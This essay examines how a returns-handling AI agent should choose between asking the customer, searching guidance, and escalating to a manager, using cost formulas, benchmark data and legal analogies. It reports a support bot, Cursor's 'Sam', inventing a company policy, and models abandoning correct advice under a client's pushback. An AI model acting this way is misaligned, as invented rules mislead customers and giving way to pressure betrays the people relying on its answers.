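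Some users have nothing to gain from a particular reading of the rule. A shop assistant who types in returns at the counter gets the same wages whether or not the shop takes back the coffee machine. She may be less biased than the customer, but she still can't decide what the shop's rule means unless the shop has authorised her to.

### Purpose and earlier rulings

The customer probably does not know why the clause exists. The shop may want goods that it can sell as new, or it may want to stop people from borrowing a machine for a party. Those purposes could favour different readings of a run with water. She probably does not know what the shop decided in earlier cases either. In the nationality program, a user who had never read the Immigration Act 1971 could easily give the wrong answer about the father's right of abode, and the program would base its conclusion on that answer. A related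 reason Anthropic gives for wanting Claude to follow its supplementary guidelines is that they often reflect knowledge or context that Claude lacks.

However, the shop could fix the customer's ignorance by publishing its reasons and rulings, which the agent could quote to her. She might then predict the shop's answer as well as any manager could. So this argument supports telling customers more, but does not by itself show that an informed customer should not decide.

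### A different rule for each customer

Suppose 100 customers have each run the same model of coffee machine once with water, and the agent asks each of them whether the machine is unused. Eighty say yes and get refunds, while 20 say no and get nothing. If the shop would have accepted these machines, it has wrongly refused 20 people, and if not, it has wrongly paid 80. Either way, it has treated identical cases differently, and the people who lost out are those who read the clause against their own interest. With a ruling on what "unused" means, the shop would treat all 100 alike.

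The split between 80 and 20 is invented, and Bench-Capon and Visser offer no measurements either. The nearest evidence concerns customers' conduct under a policy whose meaning is fixed. In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, published in October, simulated users with different habits brought the same tasks to 20 models. The customer-service part contains 132 policy cases, with guidelines from an older collection of support conversations. The team wrote the deciding facts, the tool results and the correct outcomes by hand:

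- In 71 cases, the agent must approve or refuse by rule.
- In 34, it must pass the case to a manager.
- In 12, the customer misremembers something that the records contradict.
- In ten, the agent must verify the customer's identity before acting.
- In five, the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing.

Each model handled every case 11 times, three times with a neutral customer and once with each of eight personas. Every persona conversation began with the same opening message and first reply as a neutral one. A case counted as complete only if the agent did the required checks first, made the right decision, and closed or escalated the case as the policy prescribed. The table shows averages for the 14 models that could be compared closely because they had full transcripts and a common test set-up.

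| Simulated customer | Cases completed | Failed only because of the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 72.5% | 1.3% |
| Wants the reason for the outcome | 65.1% | 9.0% |
| Gives up early | 65.3% | 7.7% |
| Worries about side effects | 68.8% | 5.9% |

The customer's persona barely changed the agents' decisions, but it did change how conversations ended. Agents decided wrongly in 8.3% of conversations with neutral customers and in 7.7% to 11.5% with the various personas. In the 34 cases that required a manager, customers who gave up early often left before the agent had taken a callback number, and completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. After an approval, customers who wanted a reason asked why the problem had occurred, and in 31% of these conversations the agent handed them to a manager unnecessarily, compared with 4% for neutral customers.

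These effects are probably larger than a typical shop would see, because Deng and colleagues chose cases and personas that had made a difference in a pilot run. It is more useful here that the decisions were stable. The policy had one correct answer and the tools supplied the deciding facts, so the customer could not change either. The benchmark does not measure how much more decisions would vary if customers had to interpret contested clauses, because it has no such clauses and does not make customers interpret the policy. DRIP-R used ambiguous clauses and found only tiny effects of the customer's personality, but its agents decided for themselves what the clauses meant.

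One persona shows how readily agents take a customer's word. This customer doubts a fact she has stated and wants the agent to check it. In the 12 cases where the policy already required a check, agents met that need in 86% of the scored conversations. In the other 120 cases they met it in 26%, because they tended to accept her correction and move on. If agents accept statements they could check against a record, they will probably also accept "it's unused", which no record can refute.

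### Users who can interpret

Users do decide what their own instructions mean. If the customer writes "send the refund to my usual account" and the shop has two accounts on file, the agent should ask which one she means, because only she can settle it.

A user who owns a rule can settle what it means. When the head of returns asks the agent to sort a backlog under her policy, the agent can ask her what "unused" covers and treat her answer as a ruling, because the unclear word is hers.

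Expert users are a harder case. An immigration lawyer could give Sergot and colleagues' program a reliable answer about the right of abode, and Gordon designed his system for lawyers, who remain responsible for interpreting the legal texts. Ignoring such knowledge would be wasteful. The expert may point to an existing decision, so the problem becomes one of looking it up. If no decision exists, she can predict what a tribunal would say, and the system can attribute the result to her: "Peter is a citizen, if his lawyer's reading of the Act is correct."

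But competence does not give her authority, and if she represents Peter, she also has a stake. Programmers should be careful for a similar reason. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned as if born to a qualifying parent, which suggests citizenship from birth. Because nobody may know the date of birth, the team made citizenship start on the day the child was found. They explained the choice in their article and called it a reasonable approximation. In a working system, such a choice could affect people who never learn that anyone made it.

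### Giving evidence and arguing a case

The most important objection is that people should have a say in how rules apply to them. A customer may notice a purpose or a consequence that the head of returns has overlooked. Courts let both sides argue about what the law means, while the judge decides. A shop's agent can do the same if it distinguishes between the different things the customer tells it.

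| The customer writes | What she has given | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran it once with water, never coffee" | A fact | Records it and checks it if necessary |
| "Your website lets people test appliances" | A pointer to guidance | Looks for the page |
| "A rinse leaves no trace, so you can still sell it as new" | An argument, with a factual claim that staff can test | Sends it to the head of returns with the question |
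| "So it's unused" | Her conclusion | Notes it as her view, not as a fact |

The agent may change its decision immediately in response to facts or existing guidance, but it should not do so in response to a user's argument for one reading of a rule, because the user has no authority to impose that reading and the agent has none to accept it.

That may be difficult for models. In the financial-advice part of *PersonaChatBench*, Deng and colleagues tested what assistants gave up under pressure by having simulated clients continue from the same first reply. The baseline was the graded points an assistant earned for its final recommendation when a neutral client stopped after that reply. Assistants lost 14.9% of these points with sceptical or contrarian clients who kept talking, compared with 5.9% with four other types of client. On one question about hedging, the contrarian client objected without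 offering any new facts, and 16 of the 17 models that had given the expected answer withdrew it.

The grading relied on a fixed reference answer, so some of the withdrawn recommendations may have had reasonable alternatives. Even so, an agent that debates the clause with a persistent customer could adopt her reading, while a politer customer with the same machine gets a refusal. The agent can avoid this by forwarding the first customer's argument in her own words, because persistence doesn't make a written question stronger.

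She also needs a way to contest the ruling. The agent should tell her which reading the shop chose and why, and how to ask for a review, preferably by someone who didn't make the ruling. She keeps any right she has to take the dispute to court.

### When nobody can rule

Sometimes the rule's owner can't be reached. The head of returns may be on holiday, or the rule may belong to a club whose committee meets twice a year. Asking the user then seems better than letting the model guess silently, because the user at least learns that the rule is ambiguous.

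The agent can do that without asking her to resolve it. It can qualify its answer, as the nationality program does: "You will get a refund if the shop treats a run with water as unused. Nobody can confirm that before Monday. Would you like to send the machine back now or keep it until then?" The customer has full authority to answer this question because it is about what she wants to do. If a decision cannot wait, the agent should choose a reversible one, as with any escalated question, and tell her which reading it has assumed.

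A user can reasonably settle the meaning herself when her reading binds nobody else and she bears the result. For example, a runner may be following a published training plan that tells her to rest if she feels "sore", and she can't reach its author. An assistant can explain what the word might mean and let her choose. In the coffee machine case, the user would be spending the shop's money.

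## Choosing a remedy by cost, and what misrouting costs

**Misrouting** means applying a remedy that cannot remove the uncertainty present, such as asking the customer what the shop's clause means. An agent also misroutes when it searches the files for something only the customer knows, or asks a manager a question she has already answered in writing. The table shows what each response does to each gap in the coffee machine case, with the correct pairings in bold.

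| Gap | Act now | Ask the customer | Search the guidance | Escalate to the rule owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact: did she switch it on? | The agent guesses what happened in her kitchen | **She says** | The agent finds more rules about use, but not what she did | The manager can only reply "Did she switch it on?", and the customer waits for a question she could have answered at once |
| Missing rule knowledge: an unread note on testing appliances | The agent may break a rule that the shop already has | She has never seen the note, so she guesses | **The agent finds the note** | The manager repeats the note, or forgets it and contradicts it |
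| Contested meaning: does plain water count as use? | The agent picks a reading, and nobody at the shop knows | She picks the reading | The agent looks for a ruling that does not exist, and may stretch the note on kettles to fit | **The manager rules** |

Some of these mistakes are easy to notice. An empty search, or a manager's reply asking for a fact, shows the agent that something is still missing. The customer's guess about a staff note is more dangerous, because the agent can mistake it for an answer and stop looking.

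### The price of each response

Every response except acting immediately takes time and can expose personal information. Asking takes the customer's time and effort, and a question such as who else could have opened the parcel collects personal information. Searching usually takes seconds and a little computing, but a search through customer records may expose other people's data. Escalation takes up a manager's time, can delay a refund for days and shows the details of the case to another person, although the agent can usually leave out the customer's name. Loss of privacy is the hardest of these drawbacks to express in money. A designer who can't put a figure on it can set a limit instead, such as never letting the agent ask who else lives in the house.

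The expected cost of a response a is

C(a) = c(a) + L × Σ p(g) e(g, a).

The first term, c(a), is the burden of response a, including delay, effort, reviewer time and loss of privacy. L is the loss from a wrong decision, p(g) is the chance that the case has gap g, and e(g, a) is the chance of a wrong decision if the agent responds to that gap with a. The sum is over the three gaps. The formula extends Dong and colleagues' calculation of the value of a single question to a choice between several remedies.

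The figures in this example are invented. An agent is unsure about a return and has exactly one gap. There is a 50% chance that it lacks a fact, 30% that it has not read a note, and 20% that the clause is contested. If the gap is left unresolved, the agent decides wrongly half the time and each wrong decision loses £40, so an unresolved gap costs £20 on average. Asking costs £1 and fixes only a missing fact, retrieving costs 20p and fixes only an unread note, and escalating costs £8 and fixes only a contested clause.

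| Response | Price | Chance that the gap remains | Expected loss from a wrong decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | £0 | 100% | £20 | £20 |
| Ask once | £1 | 50% | £10 | £11 |
| Retrieve once | £0.20 | 70% | £14 | £14.20 |
| Escalate once | £8 | 80% | £16 | £24 |

Asking is the best single step, because a missing fact is the most likely gap and a question is cheap. Escalating is worse than guessing, since the shop pays £8 for a one-in-five chance of saving £20. At these prices, asking is better than guessing if the chance of a missing fact is above 5%. Retrieval is worthwhile if the chance of an unread note is above 1%, and escalation if the chance that the clause is contested is above 40%.

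Those thresholds depend on how much a wrong decision would cost. At £400, as with the café's espresso machine, escalation would beat acting now at any chance above 4%. For a £2 packet of filters, neither asking nor escalating could save more than it costs.

The example covers only one step, but a real agent can try a second remedy if the first fails. It also assumes that a wrong remedy wastes resources but does no other harm. If the agent records the customer's guess about the staff note as the shop's rule, it may decide wrongly more than half the time.

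### What a wrong diagnosis costs

An agent that always knew which gap it had would pay £1 in half of the cases, 20p in 30% of them and £8 in the remaining 20%, an average of £2.16. Without that knowledge, the best single step costs £11. A perfect diagnosis would therefore be worth almost £9 per case, more than the price of an escalation.

A mediocre diagnosis is worth far less. The agent in the earlier confusion table, whose figures are invented, asked in 75% of cases with missing facts, searched in 35% of cases with unread notes and escalated in 10% of cases with contested clauses. With the chances and prices above, its average cost is £10.76, only 24p less than asking every time.

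Based on the same figures, the first error to fix is asking the customer when the system should search. It does this in 40% of the cases that need a search, and searching instead would cut the average cost by £2.50. It also asks the customer in 40% of the contested cases, but sending those to the manager would save only £1.04.

An agent may also misjudge the chances. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* found that models often attribute their uncertainty to an unclear question. A returns agent that did this would overestimate the chance of a missing fact. Suppose it always assumes the 50–30–20 split and therefore asks. The next table shows the expected costs under different true chances. The last column is the difference in expected cost between asking and the best response.

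| True chances: fact, guidance, meaning | Ask | Retrieve | Escalate | Best response | Extra cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | £11 | £14.20 | £24 | Ask | £0 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | £13 | £12.20 | £24 | Retrieve | £0.80 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | £19 | £4.20 | £26 | Retrieve | £14.80 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | £19 | £16.20 | £14 | Escalate | £5 |

The error barely matters when a missing fact and an unread note are equally likely. It costs most in the third row, where the agent skips a 20p search that would probably have settled the case. It costs less in the last row, mainly because the whole price of the escalation falls on a single case.

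### A ruling that serves many cases

A ruling on plain water can settle every later return that raises the same question, whereas the customer's answer about her machine settles only her own return. With the original chances, escalation has a 20% chance of saving £20, so its expected benefit is £4 per case, or £4n if the ruling serves n similar cases. The £8 escalation therefore breaks even with acting now at two cases and saves an average of £32 over ten.

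The possible outcomes behind that average are far apart. Similar cases depend on the same clause, so if its meaning is the problem in one, it is probably the problem in all of them. With ten cases, the shop has a 20% chance of gaining £192 and an 80% chance of losing £8. A large shop can accept those odds because it will lose small amounts on many questions and gain a lot on a few.

Even when a ruling can be reused, escalation doesn't replace asking. Over ten returns, the expected cost would be £168 with one ruling and no other remedy, compared with £110 for asking each customer, because a missing fact is still the most likely gap.

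The agent also has to find the ruling again when a similar case arrives. If it found the ruling only 57% of the time, which was Claude Opus 4.5's recall in the simulated bank, escalation would need three cases to break even. The agent will apply a bad ruling to later cases just as it would a good one, so the head of returns should spend more time on a question that will affect a thousand customers than on one that will affect three. She can estimate n by counting how often the question came up last year.

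### Several questions for one manager

Escalating a question has a greater downside when the manager is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent is missing a requirement for its task, such as the longest delivery time that a buyer will accept. It can search old records, ask the person or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model applies a penalty for each period that a task remains unfinished and for each search, interruption and answer. It does not account for privacy.

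Every failed search makes the next one less promising. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance starts at 30% and falls to 21% after one failure and 4% after four. In the paper's example with these values, each period of delay costs 1, each search costs 0.1 and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less. If an interruption costs 3, the agent should search first and ask after one failure. If it costs 8, the agent should ask after three failures.

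An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for the answer. In another of the paper's examples, one unit of unfinished work changed the best first step from searching to asking, and the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves had a similar effect: the number of answers rose, but the total cost fell. A shop therefore shouldn't judge its agents only by how rarely they interrupt. A returns agent could reasonably ask the manager while the coffee machine is still in the post, and keep looking for a note in the meantime.

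The manager also shouldn't always take the most urgent question first. In one example, task A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two questions, answering A first has a slightly lower cost (6.10 compared with 6.14). If the person also has to answer a third question that no search can settle, answering B first has the lower cost (7.36 compared with 7.65), because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third question.

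Wang and colleagues' scheduling method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It saved an average of 18% compared with always asking, and 29% compared with searching once and then asking.

The team also tested the method with LLM agents that chose suppliers for simulated purchases. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method cost 11% less than a similar one that ignored the queue. That saving is uncertain because its standard deviation was 27% over only ten sets of tasks. The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 packets of documents that lacked the answer, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they designed the documents.

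In this model, the person who set the task also answers the questions, so one human can settle all of them. A returns agent has to divide its questions between a customer and a manager, who can't answer for each other.

### Learning to defer

The field of **learning to defer** studies how a system can learn from examples which cases to decide itself and which to give to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Both teams trained the predictive model together with the rule for passing cases on.

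In the simplest cost calculation, one human always knows the right answer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) makes this true by defining the right answer as whatever the human prefers. If an error costs R times as much as the human's labour, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. In the returns example, R is 40/8 = 5, so the threshold is 80%, and an agent that is 50% sure should escalate.

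Yet escalating was the most expensive response in that example. The head of returns can rule on the clause, but she doesn't know whether the customer switched the machine on. A designer who set the threshold at 80% and sent every doubtful case to her would do worse than one who let the agent guess.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a helper that is sometimes wrong, a more senior AI agent. In its basic model, the senior agent is right with a fixed probability, whatever the junior agent has noticed about the case. In the returns example, the head of returns would have a probability of 60%, because she settles every contested case but leaves the agent with even odds of being right in the rest. An agent that relied on this average would have no reason to choose her for the cases that only she can settle.

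Research on retrieval makes similar two-way comparisons. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) has an agent search if its chance of being right afterwards, discounted for the delay, is at least its chance of being right now. In the returns example, one search raises the chance of being right from 50% to 65%, so it is worthwhile unless the delay removes more than 23% of the answer's value. An agent can also misroute within a single remedy. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) offers an agent documents at several prices and warns that it may buy from the wrong price tier, stop too early or spend too much.

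#### More than one expert

Newer work covers systems that choose between several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops methods for training them. Such training is expensive because it normally requires every expert to answer every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the cost by consulting only some experts on each example. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for experts who are available only during their shifts or become less accurate when tired.

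If a designer treated the customer, the document search and the head of returns as three experts, the system could learn which of them tends to be accurate on which questions. It could learn, for example, that customers are reliable about their machines and unreliable about staff notes. But the authority to interpret a clause doesn't depend on accuracy. If customers' views of "unused" had matched the shop's rulings 90% of the time, the system might start sending them the contested cases. To prevent this, the designer would need to exclude the customer from questions of meaning before training began.

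#### A queue of doubtful cases

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) limits each agent's long-run workload. Saketos and colleagues instead model the queue for human experts. Their system either gives an LLM's answer or adds the query to the queue, depending on the LLM's confidence in that answer. It adds the query if the LLM's accuracy at that level of confidence is below 1 − M/c, where c is the cost of an error and M is the full cost of one more review, including the extra waiting it causes.

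Suppose each question waiting for the head of returns costs the shop £1 a day, and she answers one question on half of all days. By the paper's formula for clearing a queue, adding a question to an empty queue costs £2 in waiting if no others arrive. Adding her £8 price makes M £10 and the threshold 75%. If five questions are already waiting, a sixth adds £12 in waiting, so M rises to £20 and the threshold falls to 50%. The agent should therefore decide more of the doubtful cases itself when she is busy. In the paper's test on medical questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when the experts could keep up, but greatly reduced costs when they couldn't.

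The system can learn how accurate the LLM is at each level of confidence only from the queries it sends to experts. If it relies on the LLM too early, it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore start it with a pessimistic estimate of the LLM's accuracy, so that it sends more queries until it has enough expert reviews. A returns agent that never escalates has the same problem, because it never receives a ruling that could correct its reading. A shop could send the manager a small random sample of the agent's confident decisions to check whether they are right.

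None of the cost formulas in these papers counts the value of an expert's answer in settling later cases. In Saketos and colleagues' model, a completed review improves the estimate of the LLM's accuracy, but the part of the system that decides whether to defer does not receive the query itself. It could therefore send the head of returns the question about plain water every time a customer raised it. A shop that used such a system unchanged would escalate too few of the questions she had not yet ruled on and too many of those she had.

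### Two public failures: Air Canada and Cursor

Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

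In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected the argument that Air Canada was not liable for the chatbot's information, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal made two C$10 errors in its addition, and its itemised figures for the tickets and reduced fares give damages of C$670.88.

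The correct rule existed, and the chatbot's reply linked to it. No fact from Moffatt would have corrected the reply, and the quoted part of the policy was clear about travel that had already taken place. The error therefore looks more like an unknown rule than a missing fact or a contested meaning. But the decision doesn't establish the cause, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The program may have lacked access to the page or used an old version of the policy, or an employee may have written the wrong reply in advance. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT was released.

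The second case certainly involved AI. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, were being logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a support bot called "Sam" told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Cursor had no such policy, but according to eWeek, the bot's email described one device per subscription as a core security feature.

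CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* quotes the company's correction, which came three hours later. The company said customers could use several machines and that it was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. By then, some customers were saying they would cancel. Goldman reported cancellations but gave no number, so the cost of the error is unclear.

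Customers wanted to know why the software was logging them out, a missing fact that only Cursor's engineers or their records could supply. There was no policy to find by searching or to interpret, so the bot should have reported that it had found none and passed the fault to the engineers.

The public accounts don't show which documents the bot had, whether it searched them or whether it could pass a question to the engineers. It may have made up the rule without searching, or after searching and finding nothing. In either case, a program that blocked any statement of policy without a supporting passage in the company's files could have stopped the email. The same check might not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot, whose wrong answer may have come from a file.

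## The order of remedies when facts and meaning interact

An agent that searches the shop's files and finds nothing can still ask the customer. If her answer doesn't settle the case, it can write to the head of returns. The order of these steps affects the total effort, because an early step can make a later one unnecessary. Choosing the order takes some care, because facts and meaning depend on each other.

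The reading of a term determines which facts matter. If "unused" means that the box is still sealed, the agent only needs to know whether the customer opened it. If it means that the machine has never made coffee, opening the box is irrelevant, and the agent has to find out whether the customer made coffee with the machine. But a fact can also make the choice between readings irrelevant. A machine in a sealed box is unused under either reading, so the agent doesn't have to decide which one the shop intended.

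| What the customer did | If "unused" means sealed | If it means never switched on | If it means never made coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the box | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Opened it, never switched the machine on | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Ran the machine once with water | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Made coffee | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The readings lead to different outcomes only in the middle two rows. A customer in the first or last row gets the same outcome however the clause is read, so an agent that escalated the case would wait days for a ruling that couldn't change the outcome.

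### From the records to a ruling

The procedure below makes use of this. It is a proposal, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. *Check the records*, including everything the customer has already written.
2. *Retrieve the guidance.* A staff note that lets customers open the box would remove the first reading from the table.
3. *List the readings that remain*, including any that an audit like Cao's has found.
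4. *Compute the outcome under each reading.* If a fact is missing, do this for each answer it could have. If all the outcomes agree, decide the case.
5. *Ask for the cheapest fact that could make them agree.*
6. *Escalate only if they still differ.*
7. *Return to the facts if the ruling requires it.* The head of returns may reply that a run with water is fine if the customer emptied the tank afterwards, and the agent then has to ask about the tank.

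The fourth step takes almost no effort and prevents useless questions. For example, an agent might want to ask how long the machine ran, but no answer would move the case out of the third row. It would be more useful to ask "What have you done with the machine so far?", because the answer could put the case in any of the four rows.

### Six orders for a single gap

In the earlier comparison of costs, the agent could take only one step. Here it can try another remedy whenever one fails. It still faces a single gap, which is a missing fact in 50% of cases, an unread note in 30% and a contested clause in 20%. Asking still costs £1, retrieving 20p and escalating £8. We assume that the agent can always tell whether a remedy has closed the gap.

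| Order | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, ask, escalate | 0.20 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 | £2.50 |
| Ask, retrieve, escalate | 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 8 | £2.70 |
| Ask, escalate, retrieve | 1 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 0.20 | £5.06 |
| Retrieve, escalate, ask | 0.20 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 | £6.30 |
| Escalate, retrieve, ask | 8 + 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1 | £8.66 |
| Escalate, ask, retrieve | 8 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.20 | £8.86 |

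An agent with one step does best by asking, but an agent with several steps should search first, even though searching is less likely to work. Being able to try again also makes diagnosis much less valuable. An agent that always knew the source of its uncertainty would pay £2.16 on average. That knowledge is worth 34p here, compared with almost £9 for an agent with one step.

The best order follows from dividing each remedy's chance of success by its cost. Let p be the chance that a remedy fixes the gap and c its cost, and take two neighbouring remedies, i and j, that the agent reaches with probability S. Trying i first costs

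S c_i + (S − p_i) c_j,

and trying j first costs

S c_j + (S − p_j) c_i.

The first is smaller if p_i / c_i is greater than p_j / c_j. Swapping two adjacent remedies does not affect those before or after them, so the cheapest order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. The ratios per pound are 1.5 for retrieving, 0.5 for asking and 0.025 for escalating.

This rule comes from **decision-theoretic troubleshooting**, the study of how to repair a faulty device at the lowest expected cost. Breese and Heckerman, in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1996), apply it to problems such as a computer that won't print, and cite a 1995 article by Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse for the approach. Lín (2013), in a paper with the same title, traces the underlying observation to work by Bellman and Smith in the 1950s.

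Breese and Heckerman separate the cost of inspecting a part from the cost of repairing it. Only the inspection cost affects the order of inspection, because the technician will eventually pay to repair the broken part whichever part she inspects first. Similarly, if the head of returns needs an hour to write a new ruling into the policy, that hour shouldn't make the agent escalate any later, because the shop will spend it whenever the clause is the problem.

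### What the ratio rule takes for granted

The ratio rule assumes the agent can tell when a remedy has worked, but it may mistake a customer's guess for an answer. Suppose it accepts whatever she says and stops there, and her guesses are right half the time. Asking first then costs £11, because the agent never tries the other remedies. Searching first costs £4.90, because the agent finds any note before she can guess. When the agent could recognise success, the two orders differed by only 20p, so the strongest reason for searching first is that it protects the agent from accepting a convincing wrong answer.

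The rule also assumes that the agent continues until it has fixed the gap. Lín notes that people often buy a new device before they have tried everything on the old one. For a £2 packet of filters, an unresolved gap costs the shop £1 on average. The agent should search once, for 20p, and then guess, because asking a question after the search would cost £1 and save only about 71p.

Remedies can also overlap. Suppose two searches would each find the missing note in 28% of all cases, but they mostly find the same notes, so the second adds only 2%. Judged separately, each has a better ratio than asking the customer. Once the first has failed, however, the second has a ratio of only 0.1, and the agent should ask instead. An agent can avoid wrongly choosing the second search by recalculating after every step, as Breese and Heckerman's system does. The system estimates the cost of several plans,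 takes the first step of the plan with the lowest estimated cost, updates its probabilities and plans again.

Some steps may help find a fault but don't repair it. For example, a driver whose car won't start can switch on the headlights to test the electrical system. Such a step is only worth taking if its cost is low. In one of Lín's examples, three possible faults have probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and every repair costs 1. Trying the likeliest repair and, if that fails, paying 1 to learn which of the other two faults is present and then repairing it has an expected cost of 2. Trying the three repairs in order has an expected cost of 1.75.

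Lín also proved that the best order can be hard to find when repairs overlap, when several faults can occur together and depend on each other, or when repairs share preparatory work in complicated ways. For example, shop staff who have unpacked a machine to read its serial number can check the tank with little extra work. If P and NP differ, as computer scientists widely conjecture, no fast method for these cases can guarantee a cost within any factor smaller than four of the lowest possible. When repairs overlap but there is only one fault, always choosing the repair with the best updated ratio guarantees a cost at most four times the lowest possible. These results describe the worst cases for long lists. An agent with three remedies can compare all six orders, but one with ten possible searches, questions and rulings would have more than 3.6 million orders to compare.

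### Two cases in which the gaps interact

Facts and meaning interact when a case leaves both uncertain. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the customer opened the box, and the shop has never decided what "unused" covers. There is a 60% chance that she never opened it, in which case the item is unused on every reading.

- Asking first costs £1, plus £8 in the 40% of cases where she did open it, or £4.20.
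- Escalating first costs £8, and the agent still has to ask what she did before it can apply the ruling, which makes £9.

Asking "What have you done with the machine so far?" saves more. If 15% of customers have made coffee with it, which fails under every reading, this question settles 75% of cases and reduces the expected cost to £3.

The advantage shrinks if the shop can reuse the ruling. Over ten such returns, asking first costs £17.95 and escalating first costs £18, because at least one of the ten customers will almost certainly have opened her box, and the shop will then need the ruling. The shop might as well get the ruling before its busy season, so that no customer has to wait for it.

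In the second case, a café returns an espresso machine, and a wrong decision would cost £400. A former employee switched the machine on, and nobody left at the café knows whether he made coffee with it. The shop could find out only by dismantling the machine, which would cost £20. The shop also has a staff note on machines that have been switched on, which the agent hasn't read. There is an even chance that the note counts all such machines as used; otherwise, it counts only those that have made coffee. Searching for the note first costs 20p, plus £20 the half of the time that the machine must still be dismantled, for an average of £10.20. Dismantling the machine first costs at least £20.

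If no such note exists, a ruling can serve the same purpose. Suppose there is an even chance that the head of returns will treat any machine that has been switched on as used, and an even chance that this machine has made coffee. Escalating first costs £8 + 0.5 × £20 = £18, while inspecting first costs £20 + 0.5 × £8 = £24. The question of meaning should therefore come before the question of fact here, an exception to the fifth step of the procedure.

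A modified ratio covers all of these choices. Let a be the chance that step A makes step B unnecessary, and b the chance that B makes A unnecessary. Starting with A costs c_A + (1 − a) c_B, and starting with B costs c_B + (1 − b) c_A. A should go first if

a / c_A > b / c_B.

Asking the customer takes little effort and often settles the question, so finding the fact usually comes first. A fact that is hard to obtain should wait if an easier search or ruling could show that it doesn't matter.

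### When a court need not refer a question

Courts in the European Union have used a similar procedure for decades. National courts apply EU law to the cases before them, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority over what that law means. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must normally send the CJEU any question about the meaning of EU law that its case raises. The CJEU set out the exceptions in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), usually called CILFIT.

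Wool importers contested an Italian charge for health inspections, relying on a regulation that banned such charges on certain "animal products". The ministry replied that the regulation plainly didn't cover wool, because the treaty's list of agricultural products left it out, and that a point this obvious didn't need to be referred to the CJEU. Italy's highest court asked the CJEU whether obviousness was a good enough reason not to refer a question. The CJEU accepted it, within limits, as one of three such reasons.

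| A court of last resort need not refer a question if | The equivalent for a returns agent |
|---|---|
| It is irrelevant, because no answer to it could affect the outcome | Every remaining reading leads to the same decision |
| The CJEU has already interpreted the provision | A search finds the ruling |
| The right answer leaves no scope for reasonable doubt | Only one defensible reading remains |

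A court that relies on the third exception must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of other member states and to the CJEU. It must also compare the language versions of the law, which are all equally authentic. A party can't force a referral just by claiming that the law is unclear, and a court can refer a question that no party has raised. An agent should likewise escalate when the readings lead to different outcomes, whether or not the customer complains about the clause.

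The CJEU kept all three exceptions in its *Consorzio Italian Management* judgment. Its press release, *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), explains that the possibility of several interpretations does not by itself create a reasonable doubt, but a court that knows of conflicting decisions by other courts must be particularly vigilant. This distinction is useful for language models because they can produce a second reading of almost any sentence on request. If two managers have already decided the same kind of return differently, that is much better evidence of a contested meaning than an alternative reading written by a model.

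The Italian court in that case had already referred one set of questions and received an answer in 2018. The CJEU held that a court must refer again if the first ruling leaves open a question it needs to resolve. A returns agent faces the same situation when a manager's reply settles only some of its doubts.

#### Giving a reason for not escalating

In *Remling* (2026), the CJEU considered how much a court must explain when it doesn't refer a question to the CJEU. A Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children had challenged the refusal of a residence permit. The highest Dutch court for immigration cases thought that existing judgments answered his question, and wanted to dismiss his appeal in a few standard sentences that didn't name any exception to the duty to refer. Its immigration chamber had decided 11,047 cases on their merits between 2020 and 2023, 85% of them with summary reasons.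 The court told the CJEU that it always examined the appeal fully, even if the summary reasons didn't show it.

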